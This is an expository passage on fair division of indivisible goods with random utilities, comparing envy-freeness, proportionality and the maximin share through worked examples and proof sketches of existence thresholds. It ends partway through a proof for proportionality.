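# Proportionality and the maximin share compared with envy-freeness when agents' utilities are random

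## What do the three fairness notions require, and what is random?

Fair division is the study of how to share resources among people who value them differently, as in inheritances, divorce settlements and the allocation of places on university courses. Much of the early theory concerns resources that can be cut anywhere, such as land or, in the standard metaphor, a cake. A cake can always be divided so that nobody prefers someone else's piece. Some collections of indivisible items, such as paintings, houses and cars, have no fair division, which raises the question of how common such collections are.

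Envy-freeness is the strictest of the three definitions of fairness compared here, proportionality is weaker, and the maximin share is weaker still. The number of items at which a fair division becomes almost certain differs greatly among them.

### The three notions on one small instance

A set of $m$ items goes to $n$ agents, and $c = m/n$ is the number of items per agent. A bundle is any set of items, and an allocation divides all the items into $n$ bundles, one for each agent, some possibly empty. Agent $i$ has a utility $u_i(g) \ge 0$ for each item $g$, and her utility for a bundle is the sum of her utilities for the items in it. This assumption, called additivity, rules out pairs of items that are worth more together than separately, like a left and a right shoe. Manurangsi (2026) points out in *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations* that almost all work on random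 instances assumed additivity until recently.

The following instance, with three agents and five items, comes from *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a survey by Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022). The names are added here for readability.

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | All five | One third | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 28 | 9⅓ | 6 |
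| Bea | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 29 | 9⅔ | 7 |
| Cleo | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 32 | 10⅔ | 6 |

Take the allocation that gives Ana {g4, g5}, Bea {g2, g3} and Cleo {g1}.

An allocation $(A_1, \dots, A_n)$ is envy-free if $u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j)$ for every pair of agents $i$ and $j$. Ana values her bundle at 8 and Cleo's at 15, so she envies Cleo. Bea values her bundle at 10 and Ana's at 12, so she envies Ana. Cleo envies no one. Each agent judges every bundle by her own utilities, so checking for envy does not involve comparing Ana's 8 with Bea's 10.

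An allocation is proportional if every agent $i$ gets at least her proportional share, which is one $n$-th of her utility for the set $M$ of all items: $u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(M)/n$. Bea's utility of 10 is above her share of 9⅔ and Cleo's 20 is above her 10⅔, but Ana's 8 is below her 9⅓, so the allocation is not proportional.

The maximin share (MMS) comes from a thought experiment. An agent splits the items into $n$ bundles, everyone else picks first, and she gets the worst bundle. Her maximin share is the most she can secure this way:

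$$\mathrm{MMS}_i = \max_{(S_1,\dots,S_n)} \; \min_{k} \; u_i(S_k).$$

Ana's maximin share is 6. She can put g1 alone, g5 alone and the other three items together, for bundles worth 15, 6 and 7. She cannot do better, because the items other than g1 are worth 13 in total and have to fill two bundles. Bea's maximin share is 7. She cannot do better, because dividing five items into three bundles always leaves a bundle with at most one item, and no single item is worth more than 7 to her. Cleo's is 6, which she can get by pairing off the four small items. An MMS allocation gives every agent at least her maximin share. The allocation above does that, since Ana gets 8, Bea gets 10 and Cleo gets 20.

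Eric Budish proposed the maximin share in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2008), while looking for a fairness standard that would work for course schedules. He illustrated it with two people sharing a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. One person gets the big diamond and the ugly rock, and the other gets the small diamond and the pretty rock. The second person may well envy the first, but she gets at least as much as she could have guaranteed herself by dividing the items into two bundles and letting the other person choose first.

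### Each notion implies the next, and the converses fail

Envy-freeness implies proportionality. If agent $i$ envies nobody, then $u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j)$ for every agent $j$, including $i$ herself. Adding these $n$ inequalities gives $n \cdot u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_1) + \dots + u_i(A_n) = u_i(M)$, so $i$ receives at least her proportional share, $u_i(M)/n$.

A proportional allocation gives every agent at least her maximin share. No matter how agent $i$ splits the items into $n$ bundles, the worst bundle is worth at most the average, $u_i(M)/n$, so $\mathrm{MMS}_i \le u_i(M)/n$.

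Both arguments need additivity. If two agents each get one shoe from a pair, and a single shoe is worthless to either of them, neither envies the other, but each gets less than half the value of the pair.

The allocation above shows that an MMS allocation need not be proportional, and this instance has no proportional allocation at all. Cleo needs 10⅔, so she must get g1 or all four of the other items. If she takes the four, only g1 is left for Ana and Bea, and one of them gets nothing. If she takes g1, Ana needs at least three of the remaining items to reach 9⅓, since her best pair is worth 9, and Bea needs two to reach 9⅔. Together they need at least five items, but only four remain.

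Proportionality does not imply envy-freeness. If Ana's utility for g1 drops from 15 to 10, her total drops to 23 and her proportional share to 7⅔, so her 8 is now enough and the same allocation is proportional. She still envies Cleo, whose bundle she values at 10. No other allocation is envy-free either. An envy-free allocation would have to be proportional, so Cleo would again hold g1. Ana would then need at least 10 from the other four items, which takes three of them and leaves Bea with only one. *Asymptotic Existence of Proportionally Fair Allocations* (Suksompong, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which an agent can value her own bundle at exactly a third of the total and one other agent's bundle at the remaining two thirds.

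With two agents, envy-freeness and proportionality are equivalent, because having at least half of the total is the same as having at least as much as the other agent. An MMS allocation also always exists, by cut-and-choose. One agent cuts the items into the two bundles that define her maximin share, so she is satisfied with either. The other takes the bundle she prefers, which is worth at least half her total and therefore at least her own maximin share. This argument fails with three or more agents, and rare instances of that size have no MMS allocation.

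Because the notions are nested, they can serve as a scale. Bouveret and Lemaître, in *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, order five nested criteria and measure how little the agents' preferences conflict by the strictest one that an instance can meet. According to Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2016), in *When Can the Maximin Share Guarantee Be Guaranteed?*, Spliddit, a not-for-profit website launched in 2014 that divides goods for the public, similarly looked for the allocation with the highest total utility subject to the strongest of the three notions that the users' utilities allowed.

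### From "does one exist?" to "how often?"

If two agents both want a single item, no allocation is envy-free or proportional, because the agent who goes without envies the other and gets less than half of what the item is worth to them. Both agents still get at least their maximin share (MMS), which is zero because any split of one item into two bundles leaves one empty. More generally, if there are fewer items than agents and everyone has positive utility for every item, no allocation is envy-free or proportional, and every allocation is an MMS allocation.

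Amanatidis and colleagues note that deciding whether a given instance has an envy-free or a proportional allocation is NP-complete. No fast general method for this is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The one-item example is an extreme case. To study typical instances, Dickerson, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Rise and Fall of Fairness*, drew the utilities at random and analyzed the probability that an envy-free allocation exists. They proved that such allocations are unlikely when items barely outnumber agents and very likely when items outnumber agents by a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with ten agents and between 10 and 30 items, the fraction of instances with an envy-free allocation rose from almost 0 to almost 1 over a short range of $m$. They left open exactly where the change happens.

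The same question mattered in practice for the maximin share. Spliddit promised its users at least two thirds of their maximin share and told them they were "extremely likely" to get all of it. Kurokawa and colleagues set out to determine how likely that was.

### The symmetric random-utility model

In the model behind most of these results, every utility $u_i(g)$ is an independent draw from one distribution $D$, the same for all agents and items. Bai and Gölz (2021), in *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations*, call this the symmetric model. It is symmetric in that, before the draw, each of the $n$ agents has the same chance, $1/n$, of valuing a given item most. After the draw, the agents can disagree completely. If $D$ is continuous, each agent's ranking of the $m$ items is a uniformly random order, independent of everyone else's, so two given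 agents share a favourite item with probability only $1/m$.

Envy-free and proportional allocations are possible because the agents value the items differently. If they all had the same utilities, drawn once from a continuous distribution, either kind of allocation would require $n$ bundles of exactly equal value, which has probability zero for any number of items. An MMS allocation would still exist, since each agent could take one bundle from the same best split.

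The model still makes strong assumptions. It treats items as alike, just as it does agents, so utilities for a house and a teaspoon have the same distribution, and no item tends to be valued highly by everyone. It also assumes that no agent tends to value everything more than the others do. Bai and Gölz object to this last assumption in particular. Giving each item to the agent who values it most is fair in the symmetric model only because everyone is equally likely to be that agent. With unequal agents, the same rule can give most of the items to one person. The original model of Dickerson and colleagues already let items differ. Their existence theorem allows an item to have a common base value around which the agents' utilities vary, as long as each agent is equally likely to value it most and, on average, values the items she wins more, by a fixed margin, than those that others win.

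Utilities lie between 0 and 1 by convention. Each agent compares bundles only by her own valuation, so multiplying all her utilities by a positive constant doesn't change which of the three notions an allocation meets. If $D$ is supported on $[0, L]$, one can therefore divide all utilities by $L$, as *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* (Wu, 2026) does. Subtracting a constant can change which notions an allocation meets, because it changes the value of a large bundle relative to a small one. Utilities uniform on $[0.4, 0.6]$ can thus be rescaled to $[2/3, 1]$, but not to $[0, 1]$. The mean after scaling is $\mu$, which is $5/6$ in this example, and proportionality is sensitive to $\mu$.

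The theorems also put conditions on the shape of $D$. A distribution is PDF-bounded if it has a density $f$ on $[0,1]$ and there are positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with $\alpha \le f(x) \le \beta$ for all $x$. The definition comes from Manurangsi and Suksompong's *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division* (2020), and Wu still uses it. The uniform distribution and a normal distribution truncated at 0 and 1 are both PDF-bounded. The condition matters most near the top of the range. The chance that an item is worth at least $1 - x$ to an agent must lie between $\alpha x$ and $\beta x$, so every agent finds some items close to the best possible value, but not too many. Utilities that are always 0 or 1 fail the condition, and so do the scaled utilities on $[⅔, 1]$, because their density is zero below ⅔.

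Some results assume less about $D$. An earlier paper, *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2018), restricts $D$ only at the top end, where the chance of a utility above $1-x$ must lie between two constant multiples of some fixed power of $x$. Utilities on $[⅔, 1]$ satisfy this condition. For proportionality, Suksompong requires only that $D$ not put all its probability on a single value, which allows the 0-or-1 case. If $D$ did put all its probability on one positive value, all items would be interchangeable and a proportional allocation would exist exactly when $n$ divides $m$.

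For the maximin share, Kurokawa and colleagues let each agent have her own distribution, provided its variance is at least some constant $c_0 > 0$. This amounts to Suksompong's condition when there is one fixed $D$, but it is stronger when there are many distributions, because the variances cannot shrink towards zero as the number of agents grows.

An event happens with high probability if its probability tends to 1 as $n$ grows, with $D$ held fixed. This limit does not give the probability for a specific number of agents, such as ten. Some theorems use a different limit. The theorem of Kurokawa and colleagues covers the case where either the number of agents or the number of items grows, so it also applies to three agents and very many items.

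The existence threshold is the number of items $m$, as a function of $n$, at which the existence of a fair allocation changes from unlikely to likely. Thresholds are usually given as growth rates. Here $m = O(f(n))$ means that $m$ is at most a constant times $f(n)$ for large $n$, and $m = \Omega(f(n))$ means that it is at least a positive constant times $f(n)$. The notation $m = o(f(n))$ means that $m/f(n)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows, and $m = \omega(f(n))$ means that it tends to infinity. A threshold may not be a single function of $n$, because for envy-freeness it depends heavily on whether $n$ divides $m$.

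### Three tools from probability

The main steps in most of the proofs are to show that a sum of many random utilities is close to its average, that this holds for all agents at once, and that each agent can have items she likes without taking them from someone else. Each step has a standard tool.

**The Chernoff bound** limits how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its expected value. If $S$ is a sum of independent random numbers between 0 and 1, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1

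$$\Pr[S \ge (1+\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[S]] \le e^{-\delta^2 \mathbb{E}[S]/3}, \qquad \Pr[S \le (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[S]] \le e^{-\delta^2 \mathbb{E}[S]/2}.$$

If an agent's utilities for 10,000 items are uniform on $[0,1]$, her expected total is 5,000. The probability that her total reaches 5,500, 10 per cent above that, is at most $e^{-16.7}$, or less than 6 in 100 million. With 1,000 items, the bound for the same 10 per cent excess is $e^{-1.7}$, about 19 per cent, so the bound is useful only when the expected total is large.

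**The union bound** extends this from one agent to all of them. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. With 10,000 agents in the example, the chance that anybody's total reaches 5,500 is below 10,000 times 6 in 100 million, which is 0.06 per cent. The bound grows with the number of possible failures. Proportionality involves one comparison per agent, while envy-freeness involves one for every ordered pair of agents, or $n(n-1)$. Dickerson and colleagues show that each pair fails with probability at most $1/m^3$, so the sum over all pairs stays below $1/m$.

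The two bounds together explain why logarithms appear in this subject. When each item goes to the agent who values it most, an agent's bundle has an expected utility of at most about $c$, the number of items per agent. For the Chernoff bound to fall below $1/n^2$, $c$ must therefore grow like $\ln n$, the natural logarithm of $n$.

**The Erdős–Rényi theorem** is about matchings. Draw $n$ agents on the left and $n$ items on the right, and link each agent to each item independently with probability $p$. A perfect matching pairs every agent with a different item, using only existing links. Erdös and Rényi (1963), in *On Random Matrices*, proved that if $p = (\ln n + a)/n$ for a constant $a$, the probability of a perfect matching tends to $e^{-2e^{-a}}$. (Their version concerns a grid of zeros and ones, in which one looks for $n$ ones with no two in the same row or column.)

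The formula comes from counting the agents and items that have no links. A given agent or item has no links with probability about $e^{-pn} = e^{-a}/n$. Among the $2n$ agents and items, the expected number without links is therefore about $2e^{-a}$, and the chance that there are none is about $e^{-2e^{-a}}$. A perfect matching cannot exist if any agent or item has no links. The surprising part of the theorem is that, in the limit, almost nothing else can prevent one.

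The chance of a perfect matching rises abruptly with the average number of links per agent. For $n = 10{,}000$, $\ln n$ is about 9.2. By the limiting formula, the chance is below one in a million when agents have 7.2 links each on average ($a = -2$) and almost 99 per cent when they have 14.2 ($a = 5$).

Threshold matching applies the theorem to fair division by fixing a cutoff and linking each agent to the items she values above it. The links are independent because the utilities are. In the example with 10,000 agents and 10,000 items, the Chernoff and union bounds show that every agent's proportional share is almost certainly below 0.55. Each agent values an item above 0.55 with probability 0.45, so she has about 4,500 links, when 14 would be enough for a perfect matching. Such a matching gives every agent an item worth more than her share. Suksompong turns this calculation into a general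 proof. Envy-freeness also requires that no agent value another's item above her own, so the cutoff must be much closer to 1.

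## How many items does envy-freeness need?

Suppose there are exactly as many items as agents. An agent with nothing envies anyone who has something, so each agent must get exactly one item. An agent with one item envies whoever holds her favourite, unless she holds it herself. An envy-free allocation therefore exists only if all $n$ agents have different favourites. Each agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the $n$ items, so the probability of this is

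$$\frac{n!}{n^n} \approx \sqrt{2\pi n}\; e^{-n}.$$

It is 1/2 for two agents, 2/9 for three and 0.00036 for ten.

### Shared favourites

A few extra items don't help much. Call the number of different favourites $F$. At most $F$ agents can hold their own favourite, because each favourite item goes to only one agent. Each of the other $n - F$ agents has to watch someone else hold the item she likes best, and no single item can make up for that, so she needs at least two. Everyone else needs at least one, which gives

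$$m \ge F + 2(n - F) = 2n - F.$$

Dickerson and colleagues used this inequality to prove their lower bound. With $m$ items, the average value of $F$ is about $m(1 - e^{-n/m})$, which is well below $n$ when $m$ is close to $n$. They proved that, for any $\delta$ below about 0.197, if an envy-free allocation exists with probability at least $1 - \delta$, then $m \ge (1 + c)n$ for some positive $c$ that depends only on $\delta$. The number of items beyond $n$ must therefore grow at least in proportion to $n$, so $n + \sqrt{n}$ items, for example, are not enough when $n$ is large.

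The proof uses only the average of $F$, so for numbers of items just above $n$ it shows that an envy-free allocation is not near-certain to exist, but leaves open that one exists in, say, half of all draws. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2025), in *Asymptotic Fair Division*, point out that the argument proves non-existence with high probability only for $m = n + o(n)$. They also supply the missing step, which is to show that $F$ is almost always close to its average. Their proof is about unwanted items, but they say it carries over to wanted ones. If one agent changes her favourite, $F$ changes by at most one, so by the Efron–Stein inequality the variance of $F$ is at most $n/4$.

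With 1,000 agents and 1,100 items, for example, $F$ averages about 657, with a standard deviation of at most 16. An envy-free allocation requires $F \geq 900$, which has probability below 0.5% by Chebyshev's inequality. In the limit, the same calculation rules out envy-free allocations for every number of items up to about $1.30n$.

### Giving each item to whoever values it most

For their upper bound, Dickerson and colleagues analyzed the welfare-maximizing allocation, which gives each item to the agent with the highest utility for it. If utilities are uniform on $[0,1]$, an item that an agent wins is worth $n/(n+1)$ to her on average, because her utility for it is the largest of $n$ draws. An item that someone else wins is worth half as much on average, $n/(2(n+1))$. Each agent wins about $c = m/n$ items, so she expects her own bundle to be worth nearly $c$ and any other bundle to be worth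 about $c/2$.

She can envy another agent only if her own total falls to the midpoint between these two averages or the other total rises to it. By the Chernoff and union bounds, with high probability neither happens for any pair of agents once $c$ is a large enough multiple of $\ln m$. The theorem requires only that $m$ tend to infinity and that $n$ be at most a constant multiple of $m / \ln m$, so the number of agents may stay fixed. When $n$ also grows, the condition amounts to $m = \Omega(n \log n)$.

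Is the logarithm necessary? For this particular allocation it is, as Manurangsi and Suksompong showed in *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?* by comparing it to the coupon collector's problem. A collector draws one of $n$ coupons at random each time and wants to know how many draws it takes to see them all. In the symmetric model each item goes to each agent with probability $1/n$, independently of the other items, so items are draws and agents are coupons. A given agent gets nothing with probability

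$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m \approx e^{-m/n},$$

and the expected number of agents with nothing is about $n e^{-m/n}$. This equals one at $m = n \ln n$. With noticeably fewer items, meaning $n \ln n$ minus any quantity that grows faster than $n$, some agent almost surely gets nothing and envies the others.

For 1,000 agents, $n \ln n$ is about 6,900. With 5,000 items, each agent wins five on average, but about seven agents win none, and the chance that everyone wins something is roughly one in a thousand. With 2,000 items, about 135 agents win none.

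This limit comes from the allocation rule. An agent who gets nothing under it may well value some items at 0.99 that someone else values at 0.995, and a different rule could give her one of them with almost no loss to anyone.

### When $n$ divides $m$, two items per agent are enough

Dickerson and colleagues left a gap between a constant multiple of $n$ and a constant multiple of $n \log n$. Manurangsi and Suksompong found that there is no single threshold within this gap. If $m$ is a multiple of $n$, an envy-free allocation exists with high probability as soon as $m \ge 2n$. If $m$ is far from any multiple of $n$, envy-free allocations almost surely do not exist until $m$ reaches the order of $n \log n / \log\log n$.

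Adding items can therefore make an envy-free allocation less likely to exist. For large $n$, one almost certainly exists with $2n$ or $3n$ items, but almost certainly does not with $2.5n$ or $3.5n$.

The existence proof for $m = rn$ uses threshold matching. In the simplest version, utilities are uniform and each agent accepts only items worth at least $\tau = 1 - 2\ln n / n$ to her. The algorithm looks for an allocation in which every agent gets exactly $r$ items that she accepts. The proof that one almost surely exists splits the items into $r$ blocks of $n$. Within a block, each agent accepts each item with probability $2 \ln n / n$, about twice the Erdős–Rényi threshold for a perfect matching, so the block almost surely has a perfect matching of agents to items. Together, the $r$ matchings give every agent $r$ items that she accepts.

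Now compare two agents, Ana and Bea. Bea's bundle is worth at least $r\tau = r - 2r\ln n/n$ to her. If she envies Ana, she must value every one of Ana's $r$ items above $1 - 2r \ln n/n$, because even one item below that level would pull the total under $r\tau$. So envy requires $r$ items that both agents value extremely highly. A particular item qualifies with probability at most $4r \ln^2 n / n^2$, and there are at most $(rn)^r$ ways to choose $r$ items, so the probability that Bea envies Ana is at most

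$$(rn)^r \left(\frac{4r \ln^2 n}{n^2}\right)^r = \left(\frac{4r^2 \ln^2 n}{n}\right)^r.$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is $n^{-r}$. There are about $n^2$ ordered pairs of agents, so the union bound tends to zero for $r \ge 3$.

With $r = 2$ the powers of $n$ cancel, so the difficulty remains as $n$ grows. There are $\binom{n}{2}$ pairs of agents and $\binom{2n}{2}$ equally likely pairs of favourite items, so the expected number of pairs of agents with the same two favourites is $\binom{n}{2}/\binom{2n}{2}$, which tends to 1/4. (For the top three of $3n$ items, the corresponding number is about $1/(9n)$.) If Ana and Bea share their top two items, the matching might give both to Ana, and Bea would then envy Ana whatever other items Bea received.

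Manurangsi and Suksompong fix this by shortening the lists of acceptable items before matching. For each pair of agents, say Ana and Bea, the algorithm removes the item Bea values most from Ana's list, and repeats this until the $r$ items on the list that Bea values most are together worth at most $r\tau$ to her. Then no $r$ items that Ana could receive are worth more than $r\tau$ to Bea, while Bea's bundle is worth at least $r\tau$ to her. Any perfect matching on the shortened lists is therefore envy-free, with no further probability argument.

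The last step is to show that the strikes are too few to destroy the matching. When $r = 2$, the algorithm strikes an item from Ana's list only if there is a second item and another agent such that both agents value both items highly. In the graph that links agents to the items they value highly, these two agents and two items form a square with four corners and four links. For a single agent or item to lose three links, two different squares would have to meet there, and every shape made of two such squares has more links than corners. Each corner adds a factor of order $n$ to the number of places where the shape could occur, and each link multiplies the probability by about $\ln n / n$. Because the shape has more links than corners, the expected number of these shapes tends to zero. So with high probability no agent or item loses more than two links. For $r \ge 3$, with high probability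 there are no strikes.

If the cutoff is slightly lower, so that each agent accepts each item with probability at least $64 \ln m/n$, a matching still exists after removing up to $16 \ln m$ links at every agent and every item, so removing two from each is easily tolerated. The proof checks the condition in Hall's theorem. An allocation with $r$ items each exists if every group of $k$ agents has at least $rk$ items on its combined lists, and in a graph this dense every group meets this condition with many links to spare.

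The resulting allocation gives everyone the same number of items, which is also useful when museums or sports teams have limited places. The theorem restricts the top of the distribution because the allocation relies on every agent finding items very near the maximum value.

### Counting allocations when $n$ does not divide $m$

When the items do not divide evenly, some agents must get fewer items than others, and those agents tend to envy the ones with more. Any single allocation is unlikely to be envy-free, but there are so many allocations that one of them might be. Manurangsi and Suksompong rule this out with the first-moment method. They bound the probability that a fixed allocation is envy-free and multiply by the number of allocations. The product is an upper bound on the expected number of envy-free allocations, and therefore on the probability that one exists.

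Suppose 1,000 agents share 1,500 items, with utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 500 agents get one item while the other 500 get two. An agent with one item values it at no more than 1, so she envies any agent whose two items she values at more than 1 in total. The sum of two uniform draws exceeds 1 with probability 1/2.

There are $500 \times 500 = 250{,}000$ pairs of a one-item agent and a two-item agent. Each pair involves different random utilities, because either the agent who is judging or the items she is judging are different. The 250,000 conditions are therefore independent, and the allocation is envy-free with probability at most

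$$2^{-250{,}000} \approx e^{-173{,}000}.$$

Each of the 1,500 items can go to any of the 1,000 agents, so there are at most $1000^{1500} \approx e^{10{,}400}$ allocations. The expected number of envy-free allocations of this type is therefore below about $e^{-162{,}000}$.

Uneven allocations do no better. Everyone needs at least one item, so with 1,500 items at least 500 agents must have exactly one. Such an agent values a bundle of $z$ items at no more than 1 with probability $1/z!$, which is at most $2^{-(z-1)}$. She envies nobody only if she values every bundle at no more than 1, so the chance is at most the product of these factors over all the bundles. The exponents $z - 1$ add up to $m - n = 500$ however the items are spread, so the product is $2^{-500}$. There are at least 500 such agents, so any given allocation is envy-free with probability at most $2^{-250{,}000}$, and the expected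 number of envy-free allocations is below $e^{-162{,}000}$.

The general proof replaces bundles of one and two items with bundles of $r$ and $r + 1$ items. An agent with $r$ items values her bundle at no more than $r$, so to be envy-free she must value every other agent's bundle of $r + 1$ items at no more than $r$. With uniform utilities, the probability that $r + 1$ items are worth more than $r$ is $1/(r+1)!$, which shrinks quickly as $r$ grows. The numbers below are for 1,000 agents, half with $r$ items and half with $r + 1$.

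| Items | Chance that an agent with fewer items does not envy a given agent with more | Chance that one allocation is envy-free, at most | Number of allocations, at most | Expected number of envy-free ones, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1/2 | $e^{-173{,}000}$ | $e^{10{,}400}$ | $e^{-162{,}000}$ |
| 2,500 | 5/6 | $e^{-45{,}500}$ | $e^{17{,}300}$ | $e^{-28{,}000}$ |
| 3,500 | 23/24 | $e^{-10{,}600}$ | $e^{24{,}200}$ | $e^{13{,}600}$ |

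At 3,500 items the upper bound is greater than one, so the method gives no information about whether an envy-free allocation exists.

The function $n \log n/\log\log n$ comes from the same calculation. With half the agents on each side there are $n^2/4$ pairs, so the chance that one allocation is envy-free is about $e^{-n^2/(4(r+1)!)}$. There are about $e^{rn\ln n}$ allocations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the product of these two quantities is small as long as $(r+1)!$ is smaller than $n$. The logarithm of $(r+1)!$ grows like $r \ln r$, which reaches $\ln n$ when $r$ is about $\ln n / \ln\ln n$. Multiplying this by $n$ gives the number of items.

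This argument also explains why the remainder matters. If $m = rn + \ell$ and the items are spread as evenly as possible, then $\ell$ agents get an extra item and $n - \ell$ do not, so there are $\ell(n - \ell)$ pairs in which only one agent has an extra item. When $\ell = 0$ there are no such pairs, so the argument does not apply. When $\ell$ is very small or very close to $n$, there are too few pairs to offset the number of allocations. Manurangsi and Suksompong therefore state the theorem for remainders between $n^\varepsilon$ and $n - n^\varepsilon$, for any constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The theorem does not cover "almost divisible" numbers of items, which are closer than that to a multiple of $n$.

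### How round-robin catches up

When $m$ is not almost divisible by $n$, the counting proof left a factor of $\log\log n$ between the known lower and upper bounds on the number of items needed. Manurangsi and Suksompong removed this factor in *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division* by analyzing round-robin, in which agents take turns in a fixed order picking their favourite remaining item. For PDF-bounded distributions, the resulting allocation is envy-free with high probability once $m$ is a large enough multiple of $n \log n / \log\log n$.

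Let Ana pick before Bea. Ana never envies Bea, because in every round she chooses while Bea's next item is still on the table. Bea may envy Ana, who has the advantage of going first. Write $a_t$ for Bea's utility for Ana's $t$-th pick and $b_t$ for her utility for her own. Suppose Ana gets one more pick than Bea, which is the worst case. If Bea picks $k$ times, her utility for her own bundle minus her utility for Ana's is

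$$-a_1 + (b_1 - a_2) + (b_2 - a_3) + \dots + (b_k - a_{k+1}).$$

The first term is Ana's head start, which is at most 1. None of the other terms is negative, because Bea could have used her $t$-th pick to take the item that Ana took in round $t+1$. Bea stops envying Ana when the other terms add up to at least the head start.

To find out how large the gains are, one needs the joint distribution of all these utilities, and round-robin seems to make a mess of it, because each pick depends on all the earlier ones. Manurangsi and Suksompong avoid the problem with an equivalent description in which utilities are drawn only as the picks happen:

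- When Bea makes a pick from $s$ remaining items, its value to her is the largest of $s$ independent draws from $D$, each conditioned on being no larger than her previous pick.
- When another agent makes a pick, its value to Bea is a single draw from $D$, conditioned on being no larger than Bea's own latest pick.

This is because, when Bea picks an item, we learn only that she values none of the remaining items more. Apart from this upper limit, her utilities for them are still independent random draws. The other agents choose by their own utilities, which are independent of hers, so from Bea's point of view they take items at random.

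With uniform utilities, Ana's pick in round $t + 1$ is worth $b_t Y_t$ to Bea, where $Y_t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, so Bea gains $b_t(1 - Y_t)$. While many items remain, Bea's picks are worth almost 1 to her, so her gains are nearly uniform on $[0,1]$ and independent across rounds. She gains about $1/2$ per round on average, and her deficit is at most 1. Most agents therefore catch up within a few rounds. More rounds are needed only because all of the roughly $n^2$ pairs must be free of envy.

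The gains and the head start $a_1$ are all uniform, and Bea still envies Ana after $k$ gains exactly when the gains add up to less than $a_1$. Equivalently, the $k$ gains and $1 - a_1$ add up to less than 1, which has probability $1/(k+1)!$. The same factorial appears in the counting proof, which is why the two bounds match. The chance of envy falls below $1/n^2$ when $(k+1)!$ exceeds $n^2$, which happens when $k$ is of the order $\log n / \log\log n$.

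With 1,000 agents and 9,500 items, round-robin gives half the agents ten items and the other half nine. An agent with nine items envies a particular agent with ten with probability about $1/10!$, or 1 in 3.6 million. There are 250,000 such pairs, so the expected number of envious pairs among them is about 0.07, and the other pairs add almost nothing. Round-robin is therefore envy-free in more than nine out of ten draws of the utilities. With 7,500 items, each agent gets seven or eight, and the expected number of envious pairs is about six.

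The formal proof must handle picks worth less than 1 and distributions other than the uniform. It uses only the first $T$ rounds, where $T$ is a multiple of $\log m / \log\log m$. Two things could go wrong for a pair. Bea's $T$-th pick could be worth less than 1/2 to her, or the sum of the factors $1 - Y_t$ over those rounds could be 2 or less. If neither happens, she gains at least $\frac12 \times 2 = 1$, which covers any head start. Each event has probability at most $1/m^3$, so the union bound over all pairs gives a failure probability of order $1/m$.

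A sharper bound on the sum saves the $\log\log n$ factor. The ordinary Chernoff bound falls only exponentially in $T$, so it would require $T$ to be of order $\log n$. It is a poor estimate here because the total can be 2 or less over many rounds only if nearly all of the gains are tiny. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove an inequality for this case in which the probability falls roughly like $T^{-T/2}$.

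Welfare maximization can't reduce the number of items needed in the same way, because an agent's chance of getting nothing falls only like $e^{-m/n}$, whereas round-robin guarantees that the sizes of any two agents' bundles differ by at most one item.

### The size of the constants

These theorems establish how the required number of items grows, but they are of little use for finding the number itself. The proof of the round-robin theorem assumes that $m$ is at least $K n L/\log L$. Here $L$ is the logarithm of $10n$, both logarithms are to base 2, and $K$ grows with the ratio between the upper and lower bounds on the density of $D$. For uniform utilities $K$ is about 20 million, so with ten agents the condition requires about 485 million items. In the simulations by Dickerson and colleagues, 30 items were enough for almost every instance with ten agents. The large constant makes the proof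 easier to write, and Manurangsi and Suksompong do not try to minimize it.

For uniform utilities, the proof of the non-existence theorem covers $r$ up to $0.1\,\varepsilon \log n/\log\log n$. This bound reaches $r = 1$, and so includes the case $m = 1.5n$, only when there are more than $10^{15}$ agents, although the direct calculation above already settles the case of 1,000 agents and 1,500 items. The simple matching argument for three items per agent has the same limitation, since its union bound first drops below one at around $4 \times 10^{13}$ agents.

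Dropping the constants and evaluating $n \log n/\log\log n$ also doesn't give a reliable estimate. For 1,000 agents, the formula gives about 3,600 items with natural logarithms and 3,000 with base-2 logarithms, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either. The direct estimates rule out envy-free allocations at 1,500 items and show that round-robin usually finds one at 9,500. They don't show where in that range envy-free allocations become likely when the number of items isn't a multiple of the number of agents.

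## How many items does proportionality need?

If every agent has positive utility for every item, a proportional allocation needs at least $n$ items, because otherwise some agent gets nothing. Under the uniform distribution and many others, any $m \ge n$ items are enough, whether or not $n$ divides $m$. At $m = n$, a proportional allocation exists almost surely, while an envy-free one exists with probability roughly $e^{-n}$.

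The reason is that a proportional share is an average, and averages over many items vary little. An agent's utility for all the items is a sum of $m$ independent draws, which is close to $m\mu$ for large $m$, so her share is close to $m\mu/n = c\mu$. When $m = n$, this is $\mu$, the utility of an average item. Any item noticeably better than average is enough for her, and a constant fraction of the items are that good.

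### Matching agents to better-than-average items

Suksompong proved that a proportional allocation exists with high probability if $m = kn$ for some constant whole number $k$, or if $m$ grows faster than $n$. Both results assume that $D$ does not put all its probability on a single value.

1. Pick a cutoff a little above the mean. Since $D$ is not a single value, there are positive constants $\delta$ and $\beta$ such that a draw is at least $(1+\delta)\mu$ with probability at least $\beta$. For uniform utilities, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.4$ will do, which puts the cutoff at 0.6.
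2. Bound the shares. By the Chernoff bound, a given agent's total reaches $(1+\delta)n\mu$ with probability at most $e^{-\delta^2 n\mu/3}$. There are $n$ agents, and $n$ times this quantity still tends to zero, so with high probability every share is below the cutoff.
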